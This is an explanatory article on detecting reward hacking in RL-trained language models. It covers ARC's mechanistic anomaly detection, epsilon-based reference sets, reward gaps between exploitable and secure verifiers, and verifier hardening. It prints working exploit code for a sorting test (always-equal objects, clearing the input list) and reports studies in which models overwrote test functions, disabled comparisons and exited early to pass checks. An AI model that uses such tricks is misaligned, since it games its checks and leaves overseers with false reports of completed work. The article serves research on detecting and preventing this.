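# Cross-environment consistency checks for reward-hacking mechanisms

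## Reward hacking and the search for abnormal mechanisms

Reward hacking is a machine learning failure in which an AI system earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring while failing the task the score should measure. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward by trial and error, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues explain in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Cross-environment consistency checks are a proposed way to detect reward hacking by comparing how a trained system earns reward where known ways of cheating work with how it earns reward where they cannot. The proposal borrows from mechanistic anomaly detection, which is research on detecting when a model produces an ordinary-looking result for an unusual reason. Experiments support parts of the check, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole.

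### A sorting task

Suppose a language model has to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers. A small program will run the function on several lists and compare each result with the right answer. Given 3, 1, 2, the function should return 1, 2, 3. The model writes this:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def sort_list(numbers):
    return AlwaysEqual()
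```

The function returns an object without sorting anything. The object defines its own equality rule, which makes it equal to everything. Python calls that rule to make the comparison, so the test comes out true for any list.

The trained model is the *policy*, a rule that turns observations (here, the task description) into actions (here, the code). The testing program is the *verifier*, and its score is the *reward*. An *exploit* is a specific way of obtaining reward without doing the task, such as the always-equal object. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes two more in its questions about exploits: code that shuts down the test process before any check runs, and a file that makes the testing tool report every test as passed.

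A verifier can also be a second model trained on human preferences or labels to score answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, advises using a program wherever the task allows, partly because a learned scorer is only an approximation and a policy can find and exploit its flaws. Programs can have exploitable flaws too, as the sorting case shows.

Models do use this trick. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any model that passed them had cheated. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set built from realistic software projects, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set built from short algorithmic problems. The researchers sorted the cheats into four kinds, one of which was tampering with comparisons, as the always-equal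 object does. On another set of software tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds more than 14% of the time.

Training can make such an exploit habitual. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four openly available models on programming problems at the UK AI Security Institute. They left three exploits open in the test system, including the always-equal object. When they described the exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. In other runs, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the models had earlier been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. Two of the four then learned to cheat. Because the team supplied the knowledge in both cases, these runs are good evidence that reward entrenches an exploit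 the model knows about, but weak evidence of how readily a model would discover one unaided.

### The reward and the intended reward

For a task $x$ and a policy's output $y$, the training reward $R(x,y)$ is what the verifier issues, and the intended reward $R^*(x,y)$ is what the designers would have issued if they could judge the output perfectly. Both are 1 for a function that sorts the list, and both are 0 for a function that returns the list untouched (as long as the test lists are out of order). For the always-equal object, $R = 1$ and $R^* = 0$.

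Researchers use "reward hacking" in two senses, and a case can meet one without meeting the other. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses the term for an agent that obtains reward without accomplishing the intended task, so a single attempt can qualify. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses it for a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls, which is a property of a stretch of training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes training that shifts a model towards outputs with high $R$ at the expense of $R^*$.

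Suppose a policy solves 40 of 100 tasks before training and fails the rest, so the averages of $R$ and $R^*$ are both 0.40. After training it solves 50, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Average $R$ rises to 0.80 and average $R^*$ to 0.50. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* would not count this as reward hacking, because average $R^*$ did not fall, even though 30 of the 100 attempts were cheats. A detector has to judge attempts one at a time, so it needs the per-attempt sense of reward hacking, which is earning high reward through a flaw in the scoring while failing the intended task.

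Usually nobody can compute $R^*$ to judge an attempt, which is why the designers settled for $R$. The reward itself doesn't help either, because many different behaviours can map to one score. Wang and colleagues describe verifiers as lossy compression for this reason. A valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score, just as the honest sort and the always-equal object both get 1.

A reviewer could read the output instead, and in the sorting case a glance at the code would be enough. Longer work is harder to review. When Zhong and colleagues had language models review the cheating attempts, the reviewers caught 86–89% on the short problems but only 42–65% on the multi-file software tasks. The policy's written reasoning, where it produces any, is also unreliable. In several runs, Golechha and colleagues saw a model reason honestly through the problem and then submit a cheat. These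 difficulties are the reason to look at what happens inside the model.

### Mechanisms, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very long piece of arithmetic. Training fixes the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, and no programmer writes the steps. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and these lie encoded in the billions of computations behind every word a model writes. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

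The network converts text to lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives into new ones. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. They change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one task to the next. Anyone with access to the model can record the activations, but a single number seldom means anything by itself.

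A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which the policy produces a rewarded output. When the policy writes the honest sort, its activations might represent something like "the numbers must come out in ascending order", which later layers would use to write a sorting procedure. When it writes the exploit, they might represent "the test will compare my result with a list", which later layers would use to write the false equality rule. These examples are hypothetical, but they show that the mechanism is in the model that writes the code, not in the code itself. The same code can therefore have different mechanisms behind it. A policy might write a table of stored answers because a table is a sensible way to speed up a slow function, or because it has recognised the test inputs and reproduces the outputs that the verifier will accept.

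A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from many outputs already known to be, say, cheating or honest, and fits a weighted sum to tell them apart. If $a$ is the list of activations, the simplest probe computes $w \cdot a + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the labelled examples, and reports cheating when the result is above zero. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a more elaborate monitor of this kind. The researchers tuned one variant of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, recorded activations word by word as each variant wrote, and trained a classifier to estimate whether a given text involved hacking.

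A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about cheating, but not how the policy uses that information. Probing also requires labelled examples, which are hardest to get for an exploit that nobody has thought of yet. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to work without any examples of cheating.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model has internally but leaves out of its output.

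His example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch it, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will be safe, but the model only predicts images, and the images would be the same whether the diamond stayed where it was or a thief took it and made the cameras still show a diamond.

Christiano's proposal starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. In these situations, the model predicts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the object keeps its shape over time. Something in the model's computation must explain this pattern. If the model tracks physics in detail, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement and reflect light, which the cameras pick up.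 This is the normal reason for the prediction. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new situation, the owner asks whether the normal reason still explains the prediction.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the picture does not change, but the normal reason for that no longer applies, because it relied on a single stable arrangement of atoms and the swap involved two. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. The atoms normally stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same. He suggests that if a thief somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define theft so that the diamond had not been stolen.

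Reinforcement learning has produced a real case of fooling the camera. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment, which Christiano worked on, where people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

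In the general version, Christiano takes a quantity $f(x)$ computed from a model's behaviour on an input $x$, together with a set $D$ of reference cases. For a new input $x'$, Christiano asks how much of the difference between $f(x')$ and the average of $f$ over $D$ comes from the reasons that explain the variation within $D$, and how much comes from something new. Applying this to reward hacking takes some adaptation, because the vault model only predicts while a policy acts. But the parts correspond well enough: the reward to the camera picture, doing the task to the diamond being there, and an exploit to tampering.

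Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs produced by a different mechanism than the one behind a set of reference cases. Christiano acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" at the time, and that finding explanations inside a large model might be impossible. Researchers' current tools for comparing mechanisms are more approximate.

### Unusual inputs, unusual outputs and unusual mechanisms

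Ordinary anomaly detection relies on external measurements. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, the ARC researcher Mark Xu gave the example of a factory that does not know what a bad widget looks like but knows that the average widget is good. It measures each widget and holds back any that are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same approach to the model's reasoning.

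The results can differ in both directions. Xu uses addition as an example of a strange input with a normal mechanism. A model that has learned to add should raise no alarm when it uses the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever seen. There is some evidence that models reuse mechanisms in this way. Simon Willison's note on Anthropic's interpretability work highlights the finding that one prompt in three languages activates similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Conversely, an ordinary input and output can hide a change of mechanism. In ARC's example, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The text could be identical whether the model does not know the answer or knows it and judges that the character would not.

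How finely to divide one mechanism from another is an open problem, and Filan pressed Xu on it. Under a fine division, a person who learns chess after other board games is reasoning in a new way. Under a coarse enough division, they are reasoning in the old way, but so is a system that behaves well until it can safely seize power. Xu called the objection extremely valid. A division that is too coarse misses cheating, while one that is too fine produces false alarms. Xu gave the example of a detector that has only seen dates before 2024 and raises an alarm when the new year arrives. For reward hacking, the dividing line has to fall somewhere between "writes code that passes the tests", which covers both an honest sort and the always-equal object, and a description so detailed that every new program counts as a new mechanism.

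### The clean reference set

All of this assumes that the reference cases contain no tampering. ARC states openly that in every case in the collection, the diamond appears to be in the vault because it is. Xu makes the same assumption in the interview, and his argument relies heavily on it. If a million reference cases are clean and new cases come from the same source, a detector can flag every mechanism it has not seen before and still expect false alarms only about once in a million cases, since anything more common would probably have appeared already. But an exploit that appeared among the reference cases would count as a known mechanism, so the detector would not flag it.

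The most convenient reference set for a policy fresh from reinforcement learning is its own training record, but if the training tasks had flaws, that record may be full of exploits that count as normal. The cross-environment check is meant to avoid this problem by comparing two kinds of environment, where an environment is a task together with its verifier. Known exploits earn reward in the first kind but not in the second, which is kept out of training. The check measures how much of the policy's reward comes from each mechanism in both kinds. If a mechanism explains much of the reward in the first kind and almost none in the second, the mismatch is treated as a sign that the policy has been gaming its verifier.

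## When an exploit becomes part of what counts as normal

An appendix to Christiano's post on the diamond in the vault allows for a few bad cases in the reference set. ARC notes that even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any reference case, the model may still assign tampering a small probability. The best explanation of its predictions would then include tampering alongside the honest reasons. The appendix proposes a way to discount the bad part of the explanation without knowing which part it is.

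### Plausibly good reasons

Suppose the diamond can appear on camera for $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the reference cases. The owner cannot tell which reasons are bad. But if the owner prepared the cases carefully, the bad reasons together should account for no more than some small share $\varepsilon$. ARC calls a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the effect:

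$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon$$

Any set that meets this condition could be the complete set of good reasons. For a new case, the owner works out how much of the case each such set explains and takes the lowest figure. If even one of these sets explains none of it, the owner assumes the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason.

When every case has exactly one reason behind it, the rule flags a new case produced by reason $j$ exactly when that reason's share of the reference cases, $p_j$, is at most $\varepsilon$. ARC does not spell this out, but the derivation is short. A set of reasons explains the new case fully if it includes $j$ and not at all otherwise, so the rule flags the case if some plausibly good set omits $j$. The largest set without $j$ contains all the other reasons and explains $1-p_j$ of the effect. That is at least $1-\varepsilon$ exactly when $p_j \le \varepsilon$,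 and if the largest set falls short, every smaller set without $j$ does too. The rule always flags a reason that never occurred among the reference cases, because its share is zero.

The check depends only on how common a reason is, so it can also flag honest reasons that are rare. In ARC's example, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the diamond stays on camera because of a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, so each kind is rare enough to look like tampering. ARC thinks such false alarms can be managed by making $\varepsilon$ smaller or by asking the AI for plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons.

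### Eight hundred rewarded episodes

When the rule is applied to reward hacking, "the policy earned the reward" replaces "the diamond appears safe", and mechanisms replace reasons. In an invented example, engineers take 800 rewarded episodes, each one attempt at one task, from the end of a training run as their reference set. An exploit earned the reward in 520 episodes (65%), honest method A in 200 (25%) and honest method B in 80 (10%).

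At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a plausibly good set must explain at least 792 of the 800 episodes. A set without method B, the rarest mechanism, explains at most 720. The only plausibly good set therefore contains all three mechanisms, so the rule flags nothing and treats every future use of the exploit as normal.

ARC requires $\varepsilon$ to be larger than the share of bad reasons, and 0.01 is far below 65%, so the rule has not malfunctioned here. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.65 makes the rule flag the exploit. A plausibly good set then has to explain only 280 episodes, and methods A and B together explain exactly that many, so the exploit can be left out. But the rule also flags method A, because the exploit and method B explain 600 episodes without it, and method B, because the exploit and method A explain 720.

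| Value of $\varepsilon$ | What the rule flags |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Nothing |
| 0.10 to just under 0.25 | Method B |
| 0.25 to just under 0.65 | Methods A and B |
| 0.65 and above | Methods A and B and the exploit |

The rule flags only honest work when $\varepsilon$ is between 0.10 and 0.65, and it can't flag the exploit alone at any value of $\varepsilon$. It can flag an exploit alone only if the exploit is rarer than every honest method, because $\varepsilon$ must be at least the exploit's share and below the share of every honest method.

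The result also depends on how finely the detector divides mechanisms. If it split the exploit into ten variants with 52 episodes each, each would have a 6.5% share, and $\varepsilon = 0.065$ would flag all ten and neither honest method. If it also split method B into eight variants with ten episodes each, the same $\varepsilon$ would flag those too. An engineer who does not already know which mechanisms are exploits cannot tell which division gives the right answer. ARC adds that the rule only works if choosing a set of reasons is like picking terms from a sum. If one could cherry-pick individual cases, some plausibly good set could always explain any given case.

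### How quickly exploits become common

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so an exploit that starts out rare may become more common. Some of the clearest measurements come from an openly available coding benchmark built around Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. The benchmark's developers, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, used it again in a 2026 workshop paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The paper adds two environments without test code, including a medical chat that the model can hack through sycophancy.

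The coding tasks are 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. The developers deliberately left a flaw in the test system that lets the model replace the real function by writing its own `run_tests()`, and they never told the model about it. An answer counts as reward hacking if it passes the model's version of the tests but fails the real ones. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for their problem.

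Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, or about one such answer every four steps at 256 answers per step. In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps. After the full 200 steps, the models hacked 79% of the time on problems they had not trained on. Another 14% of the time, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

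Controls make it unlikely that the models were confused or repeating a memorised name. Models given the same training without the flaw almost never hacked. During evaluation, the developers drew the function's name at random from ten alternatives, and the trained models still replaced it. When the prompt explained that the function raises an error if any test fails, the hack rate was lower but still about 21%, although this figure comes from a single run.

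The $\varepsilon$ rule cannot work with these numbers. If the outputs of the fully trained models served as the reference set, hacks would make up at least 79% of the rewarded cases and honest methods at most 21%. Keeping only correct answers would not give a clean reference set either, because at least two thirds of them also replaced the tests (14% of the total, out of at most 21%). A detector calibrated on those answers would treat replacing the tests as normal. The developers saw a related effect when they used the real tests to identify every successful hack and remove it from the training updates. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in, attempts to hack kept growing, and the final hack rate was 0.9%.

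Training runs vary a great deal in how quickly hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, 305 of them with the same test-overwriting flaw. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks, including correct answers that come with a rigged test function. A model that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Sampling more answers per problem or putting easy problems first could make onset earlier. Even with identical settings, using five runs to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. Engineers therefore cannot use one run to determine how long the next will stay clean.

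A low starting rate also gives little assurance that an exploit will stay rare. In Deng and colleagues' other environment, the prompt asked for minimal code and the flawed check ran only the example tests in the problem statement. Most early answers that passed only those examples were ordinary mistakes. Answers that plainly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at first, but they came to dominate as training went on.

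*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a different pattern in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models that also trained on LeetCode problems. For roughly the first ten steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then went back to solving problems honestly. At around step 25, they found a rewrite that worked, which replaced the checks with print statements. A reference set from step 15 could have looked clean even though the models had already tried to cheat.

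Exploits do not always become the majority behavior. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic examples and then applied reinforcement learning in a hackable environment. On a separate set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B ended with a hack rate of 41% and Qwen3-8B with 17%. But a minority exploit can still be too common for the $\varepsilon$ rule. Even at 17%, it would be more frequent than method B in the example above.

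In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI had trouble producing hacking with reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group saw less hacking than it expected, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. In the LeetCode benchmark, the same trick works on every problem, which may be why a model from the same family learned it so easily there. Real training sets probably lie in between, with some tasks sharing a flaw and others having none.

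Detectors without a fixed reference set can also struggle when exploits are common. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated how a model's weights would have to change to make each answer more likely, then sorted the results into two clusters. On maths problems with a disguised hint that gave away the answer, the method detected hacking well in early checkpoints. It performed worse once hacks exceeded 90% of cases, at around step 20, because the clustering method favours groups of similar size. The researchers consider this late stage less important in practice, since the aim is to catch hacking early.

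### Taking the reference from an early checkpoint

If exploits take over during training, engineers could build the reference set from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before that happens. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used a similar idea in a benchmark that tested whether an anomaly detector could pick out misaligned policies in traffic and COVID simulations. The detector was given a "trusted policy" whose performance humans had judged acceptable. This was a small or medium-sized model, because smaller models did reasonably well in these experiments without reward hacking. However, the detector judged whole policies, and a check on reward hacking has to judge individual outputs.

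In the LeetCode benchmark, an early reference set would fix the immediate problem. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems and hacked at most 0.09% of the time, so hacks made up less than half a percent of its rewarded answers. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would flag the exploit without flagging any honest method with a share above 1%.

A reference taken from an early checkpoint can also flag honest methods that the policy learns later. Suppose that in the invented example, an early checkpoint produced 200 rewarded episodes, 199 by method A and one by the exploit, before the policy had learned method B. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, method A counts as normal, while the exploit's share of 0.5% and method B's share of zero are both low enough to flag. When the engineers apply this reference to the 800 later episodes, the rule flags all 520 exploits and all 80 honest uses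 of method B.

A few false alarms might be acceptable, but training is meant to teach the policy new skills, and the more it learns, the more of its honest work the detector will flag. Reinforcement learning can also help early in a model's development. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied it directly to checkpoints from pre-training, the long initial phase of learning from large amounts of text, and found that it was effective very early and often matched the usual sequence in which supervised fine-tuning comes first. An early checkpoint may therefore predate many of the skills that engineers want the detector to accept.

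ARC describes the same problem in its diamond example. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the reference cases. If the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that was absent from those cases. The detector may then flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

ARC gives reasons to pursue the approach anyway. An AI that cannot use some kinds of new mechanism could still be extremely capable, and for some purposes it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and give them extra oversight. In reinforcement learning, though, that would mean reviewing each new skill as the policy learned it, and reviewers have the most trouble recognising cheats in long software tasks.

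ARC's third and most important reason is a possible solution that uses a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. The camera and the plate both give normal readings when the diamond is safe, whether nobody tried to steal it or the AI stopped a thief. A thief who wants to hide the theft has to tamper with both. The detector would look for a shared cause behind the two readings, and accept a new defence if it works by keeping the diamond safe. ARC set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. A coding version might use two verifiers with different flaws, since a correct sort would satisfy both for the same reason, while a policy that cheats would need a separate exploit for each.

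### Exploits too rare to count

Even an early checkpoint is useful only if engineers can choose $\varepsilon$ correctly, which requires knowing roughly how common exploits already are. Counting very rare exploits takes very many samples. In its work on early indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI tried to estimate their frequency another way.

The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints during training. The training was supervised, so the results do not show how fast reinforcement learning would spread the same exploits. Each coding problem had a flawed verifier, a secure verifier and a hint about the flaw. An answer counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed verifier but failed the secure one.

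To find rare exploits, the researchers made the model continue from a piece of reasoning that was likely to lead to one. They then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that reasoning by itself, a technique called importance sampling. For one problem, the estimate from $m$ attempts is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the opening reasoning, and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model would write $y_i$ with probability $p(y_i)$, and the source of the openings writes it with probability $q(y_i)$. If half the attempts end in exploits, but the model would write each opening only a millionth as often as the source does, the estimate is 0.5 in a million. As the source, EleutherAI used a second copy of the model, which it trained on exploits without any reasoning so that the copy's reasoning would still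 resemble the original model's.

The researchers compared these estimates with exploit rates measured by ordinary sampling:

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

Estimates above 100% cannot be probabilities, and they show how noisy the method is. The low estimates are a bigger problem for an early reference set. Over the first three checkpoints EleutherAI measured, they were two to five orders of magnitude too low. An engineer who relied on them could choose an $\varepsilon$ below the true share of exploits, and the exploits would then count as normal.

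The trend in the estimates was more useful. The trend over the first few checkpoints separated all six cases in which an exploit type later passed a 10% rate from the ten in which it did not. But most of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, and EleutherAI cautions that separating these two groups was much easier than predicting what a real reinforcement learning run will do.

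The reason for the low estimates also matters for detecting mechanisms. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The share of successful exploits with no such words fell from 62.5% at checkpoint 15 to 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that fooled the verifier, while later ones looked deliberate. A word search is weak evidence about internal computation. If the pattern is real, though, a few accidental exploits in an early reference set might do little harm, because deliberate cheating would still appear as a new mechanism. A policy that kept exploiting its verifier by accident would be harder to catch, because the same mechanism might produce both its exploits and its honest work.

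A somewhat later checkpoint would include more honest skills, but engineers would need to know when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that searches checkpoints for that moment. In three successful cases, the agent found one checkpoint before hacking appeared and one after, then narrowed the gap. In a fourth, it looked only at the first and last checkpoints, which can show that hacking exists but not when it started. The successes mostly involved shortcuts that left visible traces in the text, and the researchers do not claim that the method would find subtler ones. An auditor who can recognise an exploit well enough to date it could also remove it from the reference set directly, so this approach adds little for the exploits that are hard to recognise, which are the ones that most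 need a detector.

ARC's plan now begins by monitoring training to detect structure as it enters the model. If that worked, engineers could tell when the model learned each mechanism without having to recognise it in the text. But timing alone would not let them distinguish an exploit from an honest skill if the policy learned both during the same training run. To distinguish them, engineers need a reference set from secure environments, where only the honest skill would earn reward.

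## What makes an environment free of exploits

Suppose engineers want to turn the sorting task into a secure environment. They know about the always-equal object, so they make the verifier reject any result that is not an ordinary Python list. A policy could then write this:

```python
def sort_list(numbers):
    return [AlwaysEqual() for _ in numbers]
```

The result is an ordinary list of the right length. Python compares lists element by element, and an always-equal object matches any number, so the test still passes. The engineers have blocked the exploit they knew about but missed a close variant. Whether their environment counts as secure depends on what "impossible to exploit" means.

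### Three meanings of "impossible"

Call an output a cheat if $R(x,y)=1$ but $R^*(x,y)=0$. An environment is *secure against a list* when none of the exploits on a written list can produce a cheat. It is *secure against a policy* when that policy cannot produce a cheat even if it tries. It is *free of exploits* when no cheat exists at all, which means that for every possible output $y$:

$$R(x,y)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; R^*(x,y)=1$$

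An environment free of exploits is secure against any list of exploits and any policy. Security against a list and security against a policy do not imply each other. The patched sorting task is secure against a list that contains only the original trick, but not against a policy that finds the variant. An environment may also be secure against a weak policy but not against a list, if the list includes an exploit that only a very capable model could carry out.

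A builder can check that an environment is secure against a list of exploits by running each one and looking at the score. Showing that the environment has no exploits at all requires a proof that covers every possible output, which is realistic for very few tasks. A builder can gather evidence that the environment is secure against a policy by attacking it, but cannot prove it.

Some arithmetic shows how weak that evidence can be. If each attack independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that $n$ failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

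$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After three failed attacks, a success rate as high as 63% is still plausible, and after a hundred, a rate as high as 3% is. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks. Rates that low matter because the exploit in the LeetCode benchmark was about that rare before training and still became dominant. A failure to find exploits also applies only to the attacker that was tested, and the policy may change with further training.

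An environment passes the cross-environment check if it is secure against a list of exploits. The reference set requires that almost none of the policy's rewarded outputs be cheats. The list helps meet that requirement only to the extent that it covers the exploits the policy actually uses.

### One problem, two verifiers

A simple way to build a secure counterpart is to keep the problem and replace the verifier. EleutherAI did this in djinn, the set of coding problems from its reinforcement learning experiments. Djinn has a separate exploitable verifier for each type of exploit, plus one secure verifier.

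The easiest exploits require almost nothing, such as putting a particular string in a comment. A harder one works when the verifier computes the expected answer from the same input it gave to the submitted code. In the sorting task, it could look like this:

```python
def sort_list(numbers):
    numbers.clear()
    return numbers
```

The function empties the test list and returns it. If the verifier then sorts the emptied list to get the expected answer, it also gets an empty list, and the two match. A secure verifier would work out the expected answer before running the submission.

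Scoring the same answer with both verifiers gives the *reward gap*:

$$G(x,y) = R_{\text{exploitable}}(x,y) - R_{\text{secure}}(x,y)$$

An honest mistake can produce a gap of 1, so the gap alone does not prove cheating. Suppose a programmer writes code that sorts a list correctly but accidentally drops repeated numbers. If only the secure verifier's test lists contain repeats, the code passes the exploitable verifier and fails the secure one.

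| Submitted code | Exploitable verifier | Secure verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit that the secure verifier blocks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest sort that drops repeats | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit that fools both verifiers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

EleutherAI ran into the honest-bug problem in one of its reinforcement learning runs. The average gap rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy attempts. Qwen3-4B often missed edge cases when trying to solve problems honestly, which gave it a high pass rate on the "exploit" of inadequate tests. More recent versions of the dataset have fewer of these false hacks.

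In a hypothetical batch of 100 answers, 60 are correct and pass both verifiers, 15 are exploits that pass only the flawed verifier, 10 are honest but buggy answers that also pass only the flawed verifier, and 15 fail both. The average score is 0.85 under the flawed verifier and 0.60 under the secure one, so the gap is 0.25, and two fifths of it comes from honest mistakes. Builders can remove most of this error by giving both verifiers the same test cases, so that they differ only in the flaw. This doesn't work when the flaw is a lack of test cases, in which case someone has to look at the code, or at the mechanism behind it, to tell a bug from an exploit.

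The last row of the table is more serious for a reference set. A gap of zero shows only that the two verifiers agree, so an exploit that passes both gives the same gap as a legitimate solution.

### Hardening a verifier

Builders can also start with an existing environment and fix its flaws. In *Multi-step SWE*, the verifiers run the agent's code under a restricted account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. They stop all the agent's processes before computing the reward. When a task involves upgrading Rails, a web framework, the verifier reads the version from the running application, because an agent could edit the file that declares it. The developers then attacked the verifiers with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work.

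*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such flaws before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. *Gaia2* (2026), an agent benchmark, tested its verifier on altered versions of action sequences known to be correct. Some changes kept the sequences valid and others broke them, so the test could catch both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances.

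Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated both attacking and repairing verifiers. One language model tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a second patches the verifier, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. The loop ends when three attacks in a row fail, and the researchers then call the task "robust against the current hacker". This claim covers only one attacking policy and rests on only three failed attacks.

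They also tested the result against a list of publicly reported exploits. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, the success rate of these attacks fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it fell only from 50% to 39%, so many of those environments were still vulnerable even to known exploits.

A later version of the loop did better. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each verifier to a separate sandbox that received only the files the agent was supposed to produce. They then hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks with one model and had stronger models attack them. For Claude Opus 5, the share of tasks with at least one successful attack changed as follows:

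| What the attacker knew | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 87.3% | 17.6% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 100% | 6.9% |
| The verifier's source code | 100% | 71.6% |

After hardening, known exploits rarely worked, but an attacker that could read the verifier still found a working exploit most of the time. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints, and after hardening it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. By the formula above, three failures on a single task provide little information about that task, although the overall drop is strong evidence that hardening helps.

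One task, a repair to the astronomy library Astropy, shows why a single patch is seldom enough. The attacker disabled the function that compared results, so the fixer wrote an independent one. The attacker found a way to overwrite that too, and the fixer moved the comparison into the test itself. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and exited early. In a separate evaluation, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to exploit the final verifier, but succeeded in all three against a version repaired once using a batch of attacks collected beforehand.

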